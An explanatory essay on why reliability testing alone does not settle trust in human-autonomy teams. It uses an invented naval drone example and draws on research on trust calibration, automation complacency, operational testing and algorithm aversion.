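# Why reliability testing alone does not settle trust in human-autonomy teams

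## What trust, trustworthiness and reliability testing mean

A human-autonomy team consists of one or more people and one or more autonomous systems that depend on each other to do a shared task. Examples include a drone and its crew, or a driver and a car that steers itself on the motorway. The team's performance depends partly on the machine and partly on whether the people rely on it at the right moments. Engineers have established ways of testing the machine. The human side is usually called trust, a word that psychologists, engineers and management scholars have used to mean several different things.

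Take a naval operator who supervises an uncrewed aircraft searching the sea for small boats. Software flies the route, marks possible boats in the camera picture and lands the aircraft. The operator sits at a ground station, checks the marks, sends a patrol vessel to the ones she believes, and can take over the controls. (The aircraft is imaginary, and so are all the figures attached to it.)

Whether this aircraft is automated or autonomous depends on whose definitions one uses. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review of research on why people rely on machines badly, use "automation" for any technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls a process. That covers everything on board. Greenberg and Marble (2023), in *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming*, define automation more narrowly, as doing a task specified in advance in a controlled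 setting, whereas autonomy implies some initiative in new settings without complete outside control. By these definitions, an autopilot holding a heading is automation, and software that replans the search when fog closes half the area has some autonomy. They add that engineers can build initiative and a graceful handoff, but that autonomy is a privilege people grant, normally after testing and experience. If they are right, how autonomous the aircraft is depends as much on the operator's commander as on its programmers.

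The word "team" is used even more loosely. Research on human teams reserves it for people with distinct roles who adapt to one another in pursuit of a common goal, and Greenberg and Marble complain that engineers apply it to any collection of people and robots. In an experiment they cite by Walliser and colleagues, participants worked with a human or a machine partner, either as a teammate or as a tool to direct. Participants in the teammate condition sent more messages about the task, and sent them to machines as often as to humans. Only humans received acknowledgements and comments on performance. So calling the aircraft a teammate may change how the operator behaves without making the aircraft a teammate. For trust to be at issue, the operator and aircraft need only depend on each other in a shared task.

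### Trust and what it rests on

Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that an agent, which may be a machine or another human, will help achieve that person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The operator needs trust because she has to act without being able to follow everything the software does. If she could be certain what the detector would do, or if nothing she cared about depended on it, she would not need to trust it.

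Trust is based on three kinds of information. *Performance* is what the system does, such as how many boats the detector has found on her watch and how predictably it finds them. *Process* is how the system works. If she knows that the detector looks for wakes, she can expect it to miss a boat at anchor. *Purpose* is why someone built the system and whether she is using it as its designers intended. If they designed it for open water, she has reason to be wary when using it over a harbour. Machines have no intentions of their own, so trust based on purpose is ultimately a view about the designers.

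People use one kind of information about a system to infer another. An operator who sees the system repeatedly miss anchored boats may guess that it relies on wakes, and knowing that it relies on wakes lets her predict the next miss. Drawing on studies of trust between people, Lee and See argue that trust is fairly robust when it rests on several kinds of information but can be volatile when it rests on only one. An operator who knows only the system's success rate cannot make sense of its first strange failure.

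Lee and See conclude that the three bases of trust are levels of information, not steps in a sequence. Muir, an early researcher on trust in machines, had predicted that faith in the machine's purpose would come last, as it tends to in romantic relationships. But when Muir and Moray gave operators a written description of what the automation was for, faith came first and predictability last. A good briefing can therefore produce a great deal of trust before the aircraft takes off. A reliability figure gives direct information about only one of the three bases, performance.

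### Attitude, willingness and behaviour

Reliance is the operator's behaviour, such as acting on a mark or leaving the landing to the software. Lee and See distinguish it from trust using a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude in this model, and other factors also affect behaviour, so inferring an operator's trust from her behaviour can be misleading. An operator who trusts the detector may still scan the picture herself because the shift is quiet, while another who thinks poorly of it may accept every mark because she has four aircraft to watch.

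The main rival definition comes from management research. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters, whether or not one can monitor or control them. They argue that this willingness comes from a general propensity to trust and from the other party's perceived ability, benevolence and integrity. People take a risk only when they act on this willingness, which they do when their trust exceeds the risk they perceive.

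They wrote their definition of trust with people in mind. It applies to a party that seems to act with volition, and they remark that a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather. Researchers who apply the definition to machines tacitly assume that an aircraft, for example, is more like a colleague than like the weather, which is open to question.

The choice of definition matters because a person can trust a system in the attitude sense but not in the willingness sense. Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, describe a driver who says she trusts her navigation system to find the best route at rush hour but stays on her usual road. Similarly, one researcher could report that the naval operator's trust rose over a month, based on a questionnaire, while another could report that it fell, based on how often she overrode the detector, and both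 could be right.

Wisniewski and colleagues propose combining the definitions. A person forms a view of how trustworthy the system is (the attitude), weighs it against what she expects to happen if she does without the system (the perceived risk), and becomes willing or unwilling to use it. This departs somewhat from the older model by Mayer and colleagues, in which the willingness is itself trust and the comparison with risk decides whether the person acts on it. The scheme is still useful because it shows how reliance can go wrong even when trust is accurate. Suppose an operator knows that the detector finds 80% of boats in rough water. She believes that she would find only 60% by eye, when in fact she would find 90%. She therefore leaves the search to the detector and misses boats she would have found. Teaching her more about the detector would not help, because she is wrong about her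 own ability to spot boats.

The term "trust" is clearest when it refers only to the operator's attitude, with "reliance" used for the behaviour. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, the degree to which it deserves trust for a given task, in given conditions, with its intended users. Mayer and colleagues insist that the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete without "to do what?", and this is also true of machines. The same aircraft, unchanged, may deserve trust for finding skiffs in daylight with a trained operator, but not in a crowded harbour at night with a novice.

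### Misuse, disuse and trust that fits

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) introduced the field's terms for inappropriate reliance on automation. *Misuse* is relying on automation when one should not, and *disuse* is neglecting it when one should use it. As an example of misuse, Lee and See cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Their example of disuse is a group of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley also described *abuse*, in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects the performance of the people left in charge. Designers and managers have often made decisions about how an operator works before she makes any herself.

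False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who ignore how rare the event is. Suppose one patch of sea in a thousand holds a boat, and a detector marks 95% of the patches with a boat and 2% of the empty ones. Over 100,000 patches, it marks 95 of the 100 with boats and about 2,000 of the 99,900 empty ones. The operator sees about 21 false marks for every true one, so she could reasonably start to ignore the detector even though both of its rates sound good.

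Misuse and disuse often result from trust that does not fit the system. Lee and See show this fit on a graph, with the system's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical. They call trust calibrated when it matches capability, which puts it on the diagonal. Overtrust lies above the diagonal and tends to lead to misuse, while distrust (others say undertrust) lies below it and tends to lead to disuse.

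Calibration is only one way to judge whether trust fits a system's capability. Another is *resolution*, which is how closely trust follows differences in capability. If a software update takes the detector from finding 70% of boats to finding 95%, and the operator's trust hardly changes, her resolution is poor. A third is *specificity*, which is how closely trust is tied to a particular function and to the conditions at the time. Months of smooth landings are a reason to trust the landing software, but an operator who trusts the detector more because of them lacks functional specificity. Temporal specificity means that trust changes as capability changes over time. If the detector finds 98% of boats in calm water and 80% in rough water, it might average 95% over all its trials. An operator who always treats it as a 95% detector matches that average, but she trusts it slightly too little on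 calm days and far too much on rough ones.

A trusting disposition is also different from overtrust. Lee and See report an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which the automation's reliability stayed constant. People who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%, the reverse of what one would expect. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility to investigate, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation.

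Greenberg and Marble would drop the idea of trust calibration altogether. They argue that a machine can have benevolence or integrity only by inheriting them from its designers, so of the three qualities that make a person trustworthy, only ability remains, and in a machine ability means only predictable performance. They would instead compare the reliability a person perceives with the reliability the system has demonstrated, and call the result "reliance calibration". The proposal is modest, and both quantities are easier to pin down than trust. But the name is misleading, because reliance is a behaviour and perceived reliability is a belief. The comparison also leaves out what the operator knows about wakes and harbours, which is what she would use to recognise when the demonstrated figure stops applying.

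### What a reliability test measures

Reliability is how often a system performs its function correctly under stated conditions. To measure it, testers define the function, the conditions and what counts as a failure, then run trials and divide the number of failures by the number of trials. For the detector, a trial might be one pass over a patch of sea where the testers have placed a boat, and a failure is a pass with no mark. Suppose the detector misses 5 boats in 250 passes over calm water and 10 in 50 passes over rough water. That is 15 misses in 300 passes, so the failure rate is 5% and the success rate is the 95% above.

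That number needs two qualifications before anyone can use it. One is statistical. Fifteen misses in 300 could easily have been ten or twenty by luck, and a standard 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 3% to about 8%. For rough water alone, with only 50 passes, it runs from about 10% to about a third. A clean record has its own uncertainty. If the software lands the aircraft 300 times without a failure, the testers can find the highest failure rate *p* that remains plausible by solving

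(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

for *n* = 300. The answer is close to 3/*n*, or 1%. So 300 perfect landings are compatible with a true rate of one crash in a hundred. These sums also assume that the trials are independent. Software tends to fail the same way each time it meets the same conditions, and fifty passes over one boat in one afternoon's light are worth rather less than fifty pieces of evidence.

The 95% also depends on the mix of conditions in the test, which had five calm passes for every rough one. In a season when the sea is rough half the time, the unchanged detector would find 89% of boats. The 95% figure is accurate for the conditions the testers chose.

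Test and evaluation is the practice of judging whether a system meets its requirements and works in use, and it covers much more than this count. In American defence procurement it has two main stages. Developmental testing checks the design against its specifications while engineers can still change it. For the detector, this could mean passing over a target boat at set heights and distances, perhaps with one of the engineers at the screen. Operational testing puts the system in the hands of typical users under realistic conditions. For the aircraft, this would mean an ordinary crew on an ordinary watch, with radio traffic, bad weather and other jobs to do. Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* places developmental testing before the decision to begin low-rate production, and operational testing before the decision to produce at full rate. By the time of operational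 testing, much of the design is settled, and changing it to reflect how crews use the system is expensive.

Developmental and operational testing are less distinct than their sequence suggests. The Pentagon's Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering describes a continuum that runs from the contractor's own checks through developmental testing to operational testing. Its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers developmental testing for autonomous systems.

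Operational testing requires real operators, so it is the first chance to observe how they rely on the aircraft. Its official aims are to assess effectiveness and suitability. A National Academies glossary defines suitability through a long list of considerations, including transportability, maintainability, human factors, documentation and training. The list does not include trust, so testers who want to examine it have to treat it as part of human factors and decide for themselves what to measure.

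## Why a reliability figure does not determine how well a team performs

The official aims of operational testing leave trust to the testers' discretion. This would do no harm if commanders and operators trusted a system only when it did well in trials. Michèle Flournoy, Avril Haines and Gabrielle Chefitz made a sophisticated case for this link between performance and trust in *Building Trust Through Testing* (2020). Flournoy had been the Pentagon's head of policy, Haines had been deputy national security adviser to President Obama, and Chefitz worked at Flournoy's consulting firm.

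### The case for building trust through testing

Flournoy said that AI systems will be no use to the Pentagon unless people trust them. She was speaking at a launch hosted by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and described in CSET's *Former National Security Leaders Want DOD to Work More Collaboratively on AI*. People have good reasons to hold back. Machine learning systems are brittle, meaning they can fail badly outside the conditions they learned from, and they are hard to integrate with other equipment. Flournoy also warned that adversaries will try to poison the data and make the systems malfunction, according to CSET's *Defense Department Must Modernize to Support Artificial Intelligence Development*.

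The three authors propose a better testing enterprise, with teams who attack a system to find its weaknesses, a body to coordinate testing across the department, and a framework that fits the testing to the risk. They also want it to test quickly enough not to hold up useful systems. They see its ultimate goal as building trust with the commander who deploys a system and the operator who decides whether to hand it a task, by giving both relevant data that they can easily understand.

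Tying trust to evidence is more careful than assuming that people will trust a system once its success rate is published, and it is better than tying trust to a good briefing. Razin and Alexander (2024) point out in *Developing AI Trust* that vendors have an interest in getting people to trust a system as much as possible, whereas testers should try to find out how much trust it deserves.

People also trust devices they do not understand. *Trust in AI* (2022) argues that interacting with a black box is enough for trust, and that people do not need to be able to interpret its workings. For example, doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Patients with a new pacemaker check their pulse by hand at first, and gradually stop as the pacemaker keeps working.

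The pacemaker is a favourable case, though. The patient can check the device whenever he likes and get the answer at once, and its task stays much the same from day to day. The naval operator rarely learns about a boat that both she and the detector missed, and next month's boats may look different. The patient also builds his trust from his own checks, so the example supports experience with a device as a basis for trust more than it supports reading somebody else's test results.

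### Tate's reply

Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, quotes the passage about commanders and operators and objects to it. He wrote for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the American government. His argument rests on a definition of trustworthiness with three conditions:

1. When people employ the system correctly, it dependably does its intended job well.
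2. When people employ it correctly, it dependably avoids doing undesirable things.
3. The people it is intended to work with will dependably employ it correctly.

The condition about people is the unusual one. Tate gives the example of a self-driving car that needs its driver to act suddenly and decisively after hours of boredom. People are very bad at this, so the car is not trustworthy, however well its software drives the rest of the time. Under this definition, a manufacturer cannot call a system trustworthy and then blame its users for predictably failing to use it properly.

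A reliability test is relevant to the other two conditions, both of which contain the words "employ correctly". Testers usually meet that requirement themselves by pointing the camera the right way, keeping the aircraft at the right height and reading every mark. The success rate they report therefore assumes correct use and does not show how often an ordinary crew will use the system correctly.

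Tate objects that Flournoy and her co-authors use "build trust" to cover two different needs. The commander needs assurance, which Tate defines as enough justified confidence in a system's trustworthiness to authorise its use in specified contexts. The operator needs to rely on the system appropriately, which depends on the interface, training and familiarity as well as on testing. Tate adds that Congress and the public want other things again. Data that would justify authorising the system might do nothing to help the operator decide about the mark on her screen.

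He also claims that design and testing cannot "build in" any important kind of trust. A watchmaker can build in accuracy and a tailor can build in durability because these are properties of the product. Appropriate trust depends on other people, so developers cannot produce it alone. Finding a way of working that leads to it will often take a good deal of trial and error with customers and users.

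Some of this disagreement is about wording. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), one of the works Tate criticises, describes defence research that tries to build trust into the system. In its example, a soldier in a partly uncrewed convoy needs to know what the automated trucks will do at an obstacle. Engineers can write that need into the requirements, design a way for the soldier to ask, and test that it works. Konaev and colleagues call such features necessary but not sufficient, which is close to Tate's view. He accepts that designers have to settle the machine's side of the teamwork early, because later changes to training or the interface generally cannot rescue a bad design. The claim that "trust cannot be built in" is therefore more defensible in the weaker sense that designers can make appropriate reliance possible or impossible but cannot guarantee it.

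The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) recommends that the US Air Force adopt Tate's framework. But Tate argues mostly from definitions and examples, and definitions cannot show that reliance affects results much. Arithmetic can at least show how large the effect could be.

### One test score, four team results

This example and its figures are invented. Suppose the naval aircraft carries software that classifies each boat as harmless or suspicious. Five in six boats are of familiar types, which are well represented in the software's training data, and it classifies 98% of these correctly. The rest are of unfamiliar types, and it classifies only 50% of them correctly. In a test on 600 boats in these proportions, it gets 490 of the 500 familiar boats and 50 of the 100 unfamiliar ones right, a total of 540, so the testers report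 a reliability of 90%.

The operator, working alone, is right 80% of the time with both kinds of boat. For each boat she either accepts the software's answer or uses her own.

| When the operator relies on the software | Familiar boats right (of 500) | Unfamiliar boats right (of 100) | Team result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 490 | 50 | 90% |
| Never | 400 | 80 | 80% |
| Only for familiar boats | 490 | 80 | 95% |
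| Only for unfamiliar boats | 400 | 50 | 75% |

The software is the same in every row and scores 90%, but the team's result ranges from 75%, which is worse than the operator alone, to 95%, which is better than either the operator or the software alone.

A formula shows where the difference comes from. For each kind of case, let *w* be its share of all cases, *a* the system's accuracy, *h* the person's accuracy and *r* the fraction of those cases in which she relies on the system. Then

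team accuracy = sum over kinds of case of *w* × [*h* + *r* × (*a* − *h*)].

Relying on the software for familiar boats gains 18 percentage points on five sixths of the cases, which adds 15 points to the operator's 80%. Relying on it for unfamiliar boats loses 30 points on the remaining sixth, which subtracts 5. The reliability test measures only the average of *a*, not *h* or *r*, and averaging hides the variation in *a* that makes *r* important.

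The possible range is wider than the table shows, because the table assumes that the operator follows one rule for each kind of boat. She might also recognise particular mistakes. If her errors and the software's are independent, at least one of them is right on 98% of boats, and both are right on 72%. The team would be right on 98% if she always picked the correct answer when only one of them had it, and on 72% if she always picked the wrong one.

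Improving the system can also make the team worse. Suppose an update makes the software perfect on familiar boats but leaves its accuracy at 50% on the others, raising its test score from 90% to nearly 92%. An operator who used to rely on the software only for familiar boats hears about the improvement and starts to rely on it for everything. Her team's accuracy falls from 95% to nearly 92%.

Some evidence supports the example's gap between familiar and unfamiliar cases. Konaev and colleagues reported in 2021 that machine learning systems performed well in stable test environments but could not yet handle novel situations reliably. They cite the Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. Its software recognised pedestrians very accurately in simulations but did much worse with people who behaved unexpectedly, for instance by walking a bicycle across the road. The gap may be smaller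 in newer systems, but the National Academies committee considered it certain that deployed models would meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in ways nobody anticipated.

The assumption about the operator is easier to challenge. Someone who has never seen a type of boat may also do worse with it, and if her accuracy fell to 50% as well, relying on the software for those boats would not lower the team's accuracy. Her reliance on the software affects the team's performance only where *a* and *h* differ. If the system is better than the person in every kind of case, she should always rely on it, and if she does, the reliability figure nearly determines how well the team performs. Electrocardiogram machines are probably closer to this situation than boat classifiers are.

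The 95% result also requires the operator to tell familiar boats from unfamiliar ones, which may be hard when a new type resembles an old one. The formula treats her own accuracy as fixed at 80%, although months of accepting the software's answers might lower it. The example shows that teams can perform very differently with the same test score. Experiments are needed to find out how people actually decide when to accept the software's answers.

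### How much a clean record is worth

So far the 98% and the 50% have been treated as exact. In practice, testers have to estimate such figures from a limited number of trials, and this gets harder as a system becomes more reliable.

The aircraft's 300 perfect landings illustrated the general rule for a record without failures: after *n* independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. (The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.)

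Testers can also use the rule to work out how many trials they need. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in a thousand, they need about 3,000 trials without a failure, and for one in 100,000 they need about 300,000. If a single failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the first claim then requires about 4,700 trials. Running this many trials soon becomes impractical with uncrewed aircraft and real boats.

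The bound also holds only for the conditions the testers sampled. Suppose a system completes 300 trials without a failure, and 290 of them involve familiar cases and 10 unfamiliar ones. The upper bound on the failure rate is 1% for that mixture, but 26% for the unfamiliar cases alone. If the testers had included no unfamiliar cases, their results would be compatible with any failure rate on those cases, even 100%.

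Engineers avoid this problem with many machines by relying on theory. If a wing holds at two loads, they can reasonably expect it to hold at the loads in between. The American Department of Defense warns that this kind of inference often fails for machine learning, because a small change in the input can produce a chaotic change in the output, and there is no underlying theory to predict where that will happen. Successful passes at 300 and 500 metres are therefore weaker evidence about a pass at 400 than tests of a wing at two loads are about the loads in between.

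The National Academies distinguish between sound data, in which every example is legitimate, and complete data, which cover everything the system could meet. An engineer can check soundness by looking at each picture of a boat and confirming that it is a fair example. Completeness is much harder to achieve, even with wider sampling, because nobody can list all the boats, paint schemes and sea states that the aircraft will encounter.

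A system can face far more cases in use than it did in testing. Razin and Alexander report that before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, testers had tried the Patriot air defence system on hundreds of simulated aircraft tracks and far fewer real ones, and that it then faced tens of thousands of friendly sorties, many with features absent from the tests. For example, 300 trials without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of 1%, which would mean 300 failures over 30,000 sorties.

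### Results that go out of date

A test result applies to the version of the system the testers had and the conditions they could arrange. With a conventional aircraft, the system and the conditions may stay much the same for years, so the US Air Force has traditionally cleared an aircraft for use once it has passed both stages of testing. The National Academies committee concluded that this process, which had served most weapon systems well for seventy years, does not work for AI.

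One reason is that a reliability figure may not hold after a software update. The committee expects developers to keep retraining models as conditions change, and says they must evaluate each new model in both the old and new conditions. Retraining can change a large part of a model at once, so an update that trains the detector on fog might make it worse in harbours. The 3,000 failure-free trials that supported a failure rate below one in a thousand tested the previous version. A developer who releases a new version every month would need another 3,000 trials each month, or a good argument that the old results still apply.

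Some systems also keep learning while in use, so they can change without anyone releasing a new version. The committee expects that units in remote places with poor connections will have to retrain and retest their own models in the field. Two aircraft with the same name and test report could then behave differently.

Opponents also change their tactics. Flournoy herself said at the launch of her report that "the adversary gets a vote". In the invented example, an operator who always relies on the classifier does better than she would alone only while unfamiliar boats make up less than three eighths of the traffic. Smugglers who notice which boats attract attention will switch to others. If they raise the unfamiliar share to half, the unchanged software's accuracy falls from 90% to 74%, while an operator who relies on it only for familiar boats still achieves 89%.

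Most advocates of testing have concluded that it must continue after fielding. Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that nobody can treat testing as "one and done" any longer. CSET's *Repurposing the Wheel* (2023) recommends that government agencies set up processes for retesting systems as they change. Retesting solves the problem of an outdated reliability score if the money and test ranges are available.

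An update can make an operator's knowledge of the software outdated without changing its overall score. Suppose an update improves the classifier to 98% on the unfamiliar sixth of boats but lowers it to 50% on a different sixth that it used to handle well. A retest would again give exactly 90%, and the testers might report that nothing had changed. The operator has learned to rely on the software for the old familiar types and to use her own judgement for the rest. If she continues to do so, her accuracy with the software falls from 95% to 87%. Somebody has to discover which boats the software now handles poorly and tell her, and a retest that reports only the overall score will not reveal this.

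### What testing the whole team adds

Reliability testing is still necessary. Only testing could have revealed the split between 98% and 50%, and without it nobody could teach the operator where to rely on the software. A test report that gave those two figures would be far more useful to her than one that gave 90%, and it is the kind of "relevant, easily understandable data" that Flournoy and her co-authors had in mind. Tate does not want less testing either. He thinks testing should produce the evidence for an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is trustworthy enough for a stated use, and he counts reliability testing as part of that evidence.

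Advocates of testing can also answer that the people and the system should be tested together. Ordinary operators would classify boats with the software's help, and testers would score the team's decisions. This is already partly official policy. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) lists calibrated trust and human-machine teaming among the areas that developmental testing should cover. *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), from the Pentagon's digital and AI office (CDAO), separates tests of the AI model from tests of how well it helps people understand a situation and make decisions. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a think tank, also observes that technical measures may not track performance in operations, which is a good reason to measure that performance directly.

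A whole-team test addresses much of Tate's objection. It provides evidence of whether the intended people use the system correctly, and it would show whether the operator's team was at 75% or 95%. Anyone who argues that testing cannot address trust has to explain why this kind of test does not count.

But a team score, like a reliability score, may not show how the team arrived at it. Suppose two operators use the original classifier. One always relies on it and scores 90%. The other is more cautious. She never relies on it for unfamiliar boats and relies on it for only two thirds of the familiar ones, and she also scores 90%. When the smugglers change their boats and half the traffic is unfamiliar, the operator who always relies on the classifier falls to 74%, while the cautious one gets 86%. To tell these operators apart in advance, testers would have to record when each relied on the software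 as well as whether the team was right.

People may also behave differently during a test. Tate cites AI systems for reading medical images that helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments. In clinical practice, the systems raised costs without improving detection, and in some cases patients did worse. He attributes this to a "laboratory effect", in which people act differently because they know they are in an experiment. His source for the effect is a 2008 study of radiologists, seven years older than the clinical results he cites, so his explanation of those results is plausible but untested. A crew that knows evaluators are watching does have a reason to check the software's answers more carefully than it would on a routine night months into a deployment.

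Rare failures are especially hard to study in a team test. If the software fails once in a thousand cases, most crews will never see a failure during the test, and testers will learn nothing about how those crews would respond to one. Testers can stage failures, but then the relevant sample size is the number of crews. If 20 crews each face one staged failure and all of them catch it, the equation behind the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 14% on the share of crews who would miss it. Crews who expect staged failures will probably be more alert than crews who do not.

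A whole-team test therefore cannot settle how people will rely on the system once they have more experience with it. The National Academies committee says that users keep adjusting their confidence in an AI system for as long as they use it. It expects that good performance on low-risk tasks will generally make users more confident in the system on high-risk ones. That prediction may well be accurate, but good performance on low-risk tasks is not always a good reason to trust a system on high-risk ones. Months of correct answers about familiar boats would give the naval operator no reason to believe the classifier about an unfamiliar one. If she came to believe it anyway, her team's performance would fall from 95% towards 90%, but a test that finished in her first week would have recorded 95%.

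## Laboratory experiments on reliability and reliance

In the formula for team accuracy, *r* is the share of cases in which the operator relies on the software. She decides case by case, usually without knowing how accurate the software is. Psychologists have studied how people make these decisions since the 1980s. Their main advantage over field testers is that they can fix a machine's reliability at 60% or 90%, choose where its errors occur, and count how often people rely on it.

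### Trust weighed against self-confidence

In 1992 Lee and Moray published an experiment on a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators could control the plant by hand, leave it to automatic controllers, or switch between the two, and they rated their trust as they went. The researchers introduced faults and recorded how trust and control strategy changed. From these records they built what they called a trust transfer function, an equation for how trust moves over time. In simplified form it is

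trust now = φ × (trust before) + (effect of recent performance) − (effect of any fault),

where φ lies between 0 and 1. If φ were 0.6 (an invented value), about a fifth of the damage from a single fault would remain three runs later, even if the plant had worked perfectly since. An operator's trust on a given day therefore depends on the order in which good and bad results arrived as well as on how many there were. A reliability figure keeps only the count.

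Lee and Moray studied what operators did when a fault occurred and concluded that trust alone did not explain the choice between manual and automatic control. They proposed that operators compare their trust in the controller with their confidence in running the plant themselves. Lee's doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, examined the idea in four experiments on the same kind of plant, and he and Moray published a paper under that title in 1994. In general, operators used the automation when their trust exceeded their self-confidence and took manual control otherwise. A model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias accounted for 61% to 87% of the variance in the use of the three automatic controllers. Those figures are high for psychology, but the individual biases, which are standing preferences for one mode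 or the other, explain some of that variance.

If this is right, two naval operators who trust the same detector equally could differ in whether they rely on it, because one is more confident in her own eyesight.

Muir and Moray found much the same link between trust and use in a later process-control experiment. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and did the job by hand when they didn't. They also monitored the automation less the more they trusted it. Some reduction in monitoring is intended, since an operator who watches everything the machine does saves little work. But anything that raises trust, including real improvements in performance, may also make operators less likely to notice a failure.

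### Steady reliability and missed failures

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested this worry in two experiments with forty people, using a flight simulation on an ordinary PC. In the main experiment, participants steered and managed fuel by hand over four 30-minute sessions while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which participants had to catch themselves. Reliability was the share of malfunctions that the routine detected. It stayed constant for some participants, at either 9 in 16 or 14 in 16, and switched between those two levels every ten minutes for the others.

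After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability caught roughly a third of the malfunctions it missed, while people using automation with variable reliability caught roughly four fifths. This was the first experimental evidence for automation complacency, which is poor monitoring of an automated system by someone who expects it to work.

At those rates, the routine that alternated between low and high reliability would miss nine of 32 malfunctions, and a person who caught four fifths of those nine would let about two through. The routine with constant high reliability would miss only four. If its users caught a third of them, as the constant groups did overall, between two and three would get through, so the team with the more reliable routine would do slightly worse.

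This is the paradox that people usually have in mind when they say that reliability breeds complacency, and it is easy to overstate. The experiment's main contrast was between steady and changing reliability. The support for a separate effect of *high* reliability comes largely from later work, such as an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in which people monitored a system less well when it was more reliable. Also, worse detection of the remaining failures does not necessarily mean more undetected failures. If a system's reliability is *R* and the operator catches a share *D* of its failures, the share of cases that go wrong unnoticed is

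(1 − *R*) × (1 − *D*).

If an update raises *R* from 90% to 99% and the operator, who used to catch 80% of failures, becomes so complacent that she catches none, undetected failures still fall from 2% to 1% of cases. But if the update raises *R* only to 92% and her detection rate falls to 60%, undetected failures rise from 2% to 3.2%. The paradox is harmful when the operator had been catching most failures and the improvement is small, or when a commander removed other safeguards because he was counting on her to catch 80%.

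The control experiment matters as much as the main one because it shows that steady reliability affected people's monitoring only when they had other tasks. When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently whether or not the automation's reliability varied. A naval operator has other tasks on most watches, but a tester's volunteer, seated in front of one screen, may not.

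Researchers dispute whether "complacency" is a fair word for this. Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that nobody should call an operator complacent just because she missed a failure. An operator watching several instruments should look least often at the one that seldom fails, so she will miss some of its failures even if she divides her attention perfectly. To show complacency, a researcher has to show that she looked less often than she should have, and few experiments calculate how often that is.

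Schuler's (2024) dissertation, *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, offers some support for this more charitable view. It includes a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier experiments) of how people respond to automated alarms. The analysis separates *positive predictive value*, the share of alarms that are genuine, from *negative predictive value*, the share of silences that correctly mean nothing is wrong. As these values rose, people more often acted on the alarm or the silence without checking (regression coefficients of 0.74 for alarms and 0.89 for silences) and cross-checked less (−0.52 and −0.90). People in these experiments were sensitive to how good the automation was and used that knowledge to decide when to stop checking.

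Schuler then ran his own experiments, in which people used an aid to look for threats in pictures while keeping a moving target on track. The first had 25 people in each of five conditions. Feedback after each trial let participants adjust separately to alarms and to silences, and their behaviour moved towards the optimum he had calculated. They also gave up some accuracy in finding threats so they could attend to the tracking task. They relied too much on the aid if judged by threat detection alone, but they may have been behaving sensibly given that they were trying to maximise their total score.

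An automated aid's first failure after a long run of good performance is the hardest for an operator to handle. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues compared first failures in which the aid gave no advice with those in which it gave wrong advice. Wrong advice reduced accuracy far more. Without advice, the operator has to diagnose the fault herself, whereas wrong advice gives her an answer she has good reason to believe.

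Researchers call this second problem automation bias, which means following automated advice, or failing to act when none is given, despite other available evidence. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed both problems in 2010, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They concluded that both affect experts as well as novices, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias. They gave attention a central role in both.

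### What a visible error does

Other experiments seem to point in the opposite direction, towards people who abandon good systems too quickly. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, ran three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students looked at slides of the terrain around Fort Sill, an army post nearby, and said whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid gave its own answer. At first the students considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After watching it make errors, they distrusted even aids that were reliable. (An explanation of why the aid might err restored their trust, whether or not the aid deserved it.)

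The best-known result of this sort comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In five studies, participants chose whether the money they earned would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Some studies involved forecasting MBA students' performance from their application data, and others involved forecasting how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. The model was better at both tasks. Before choosing, some participants saw a series of the model's forecasts and how each turned out. This made them less confident in the model and less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

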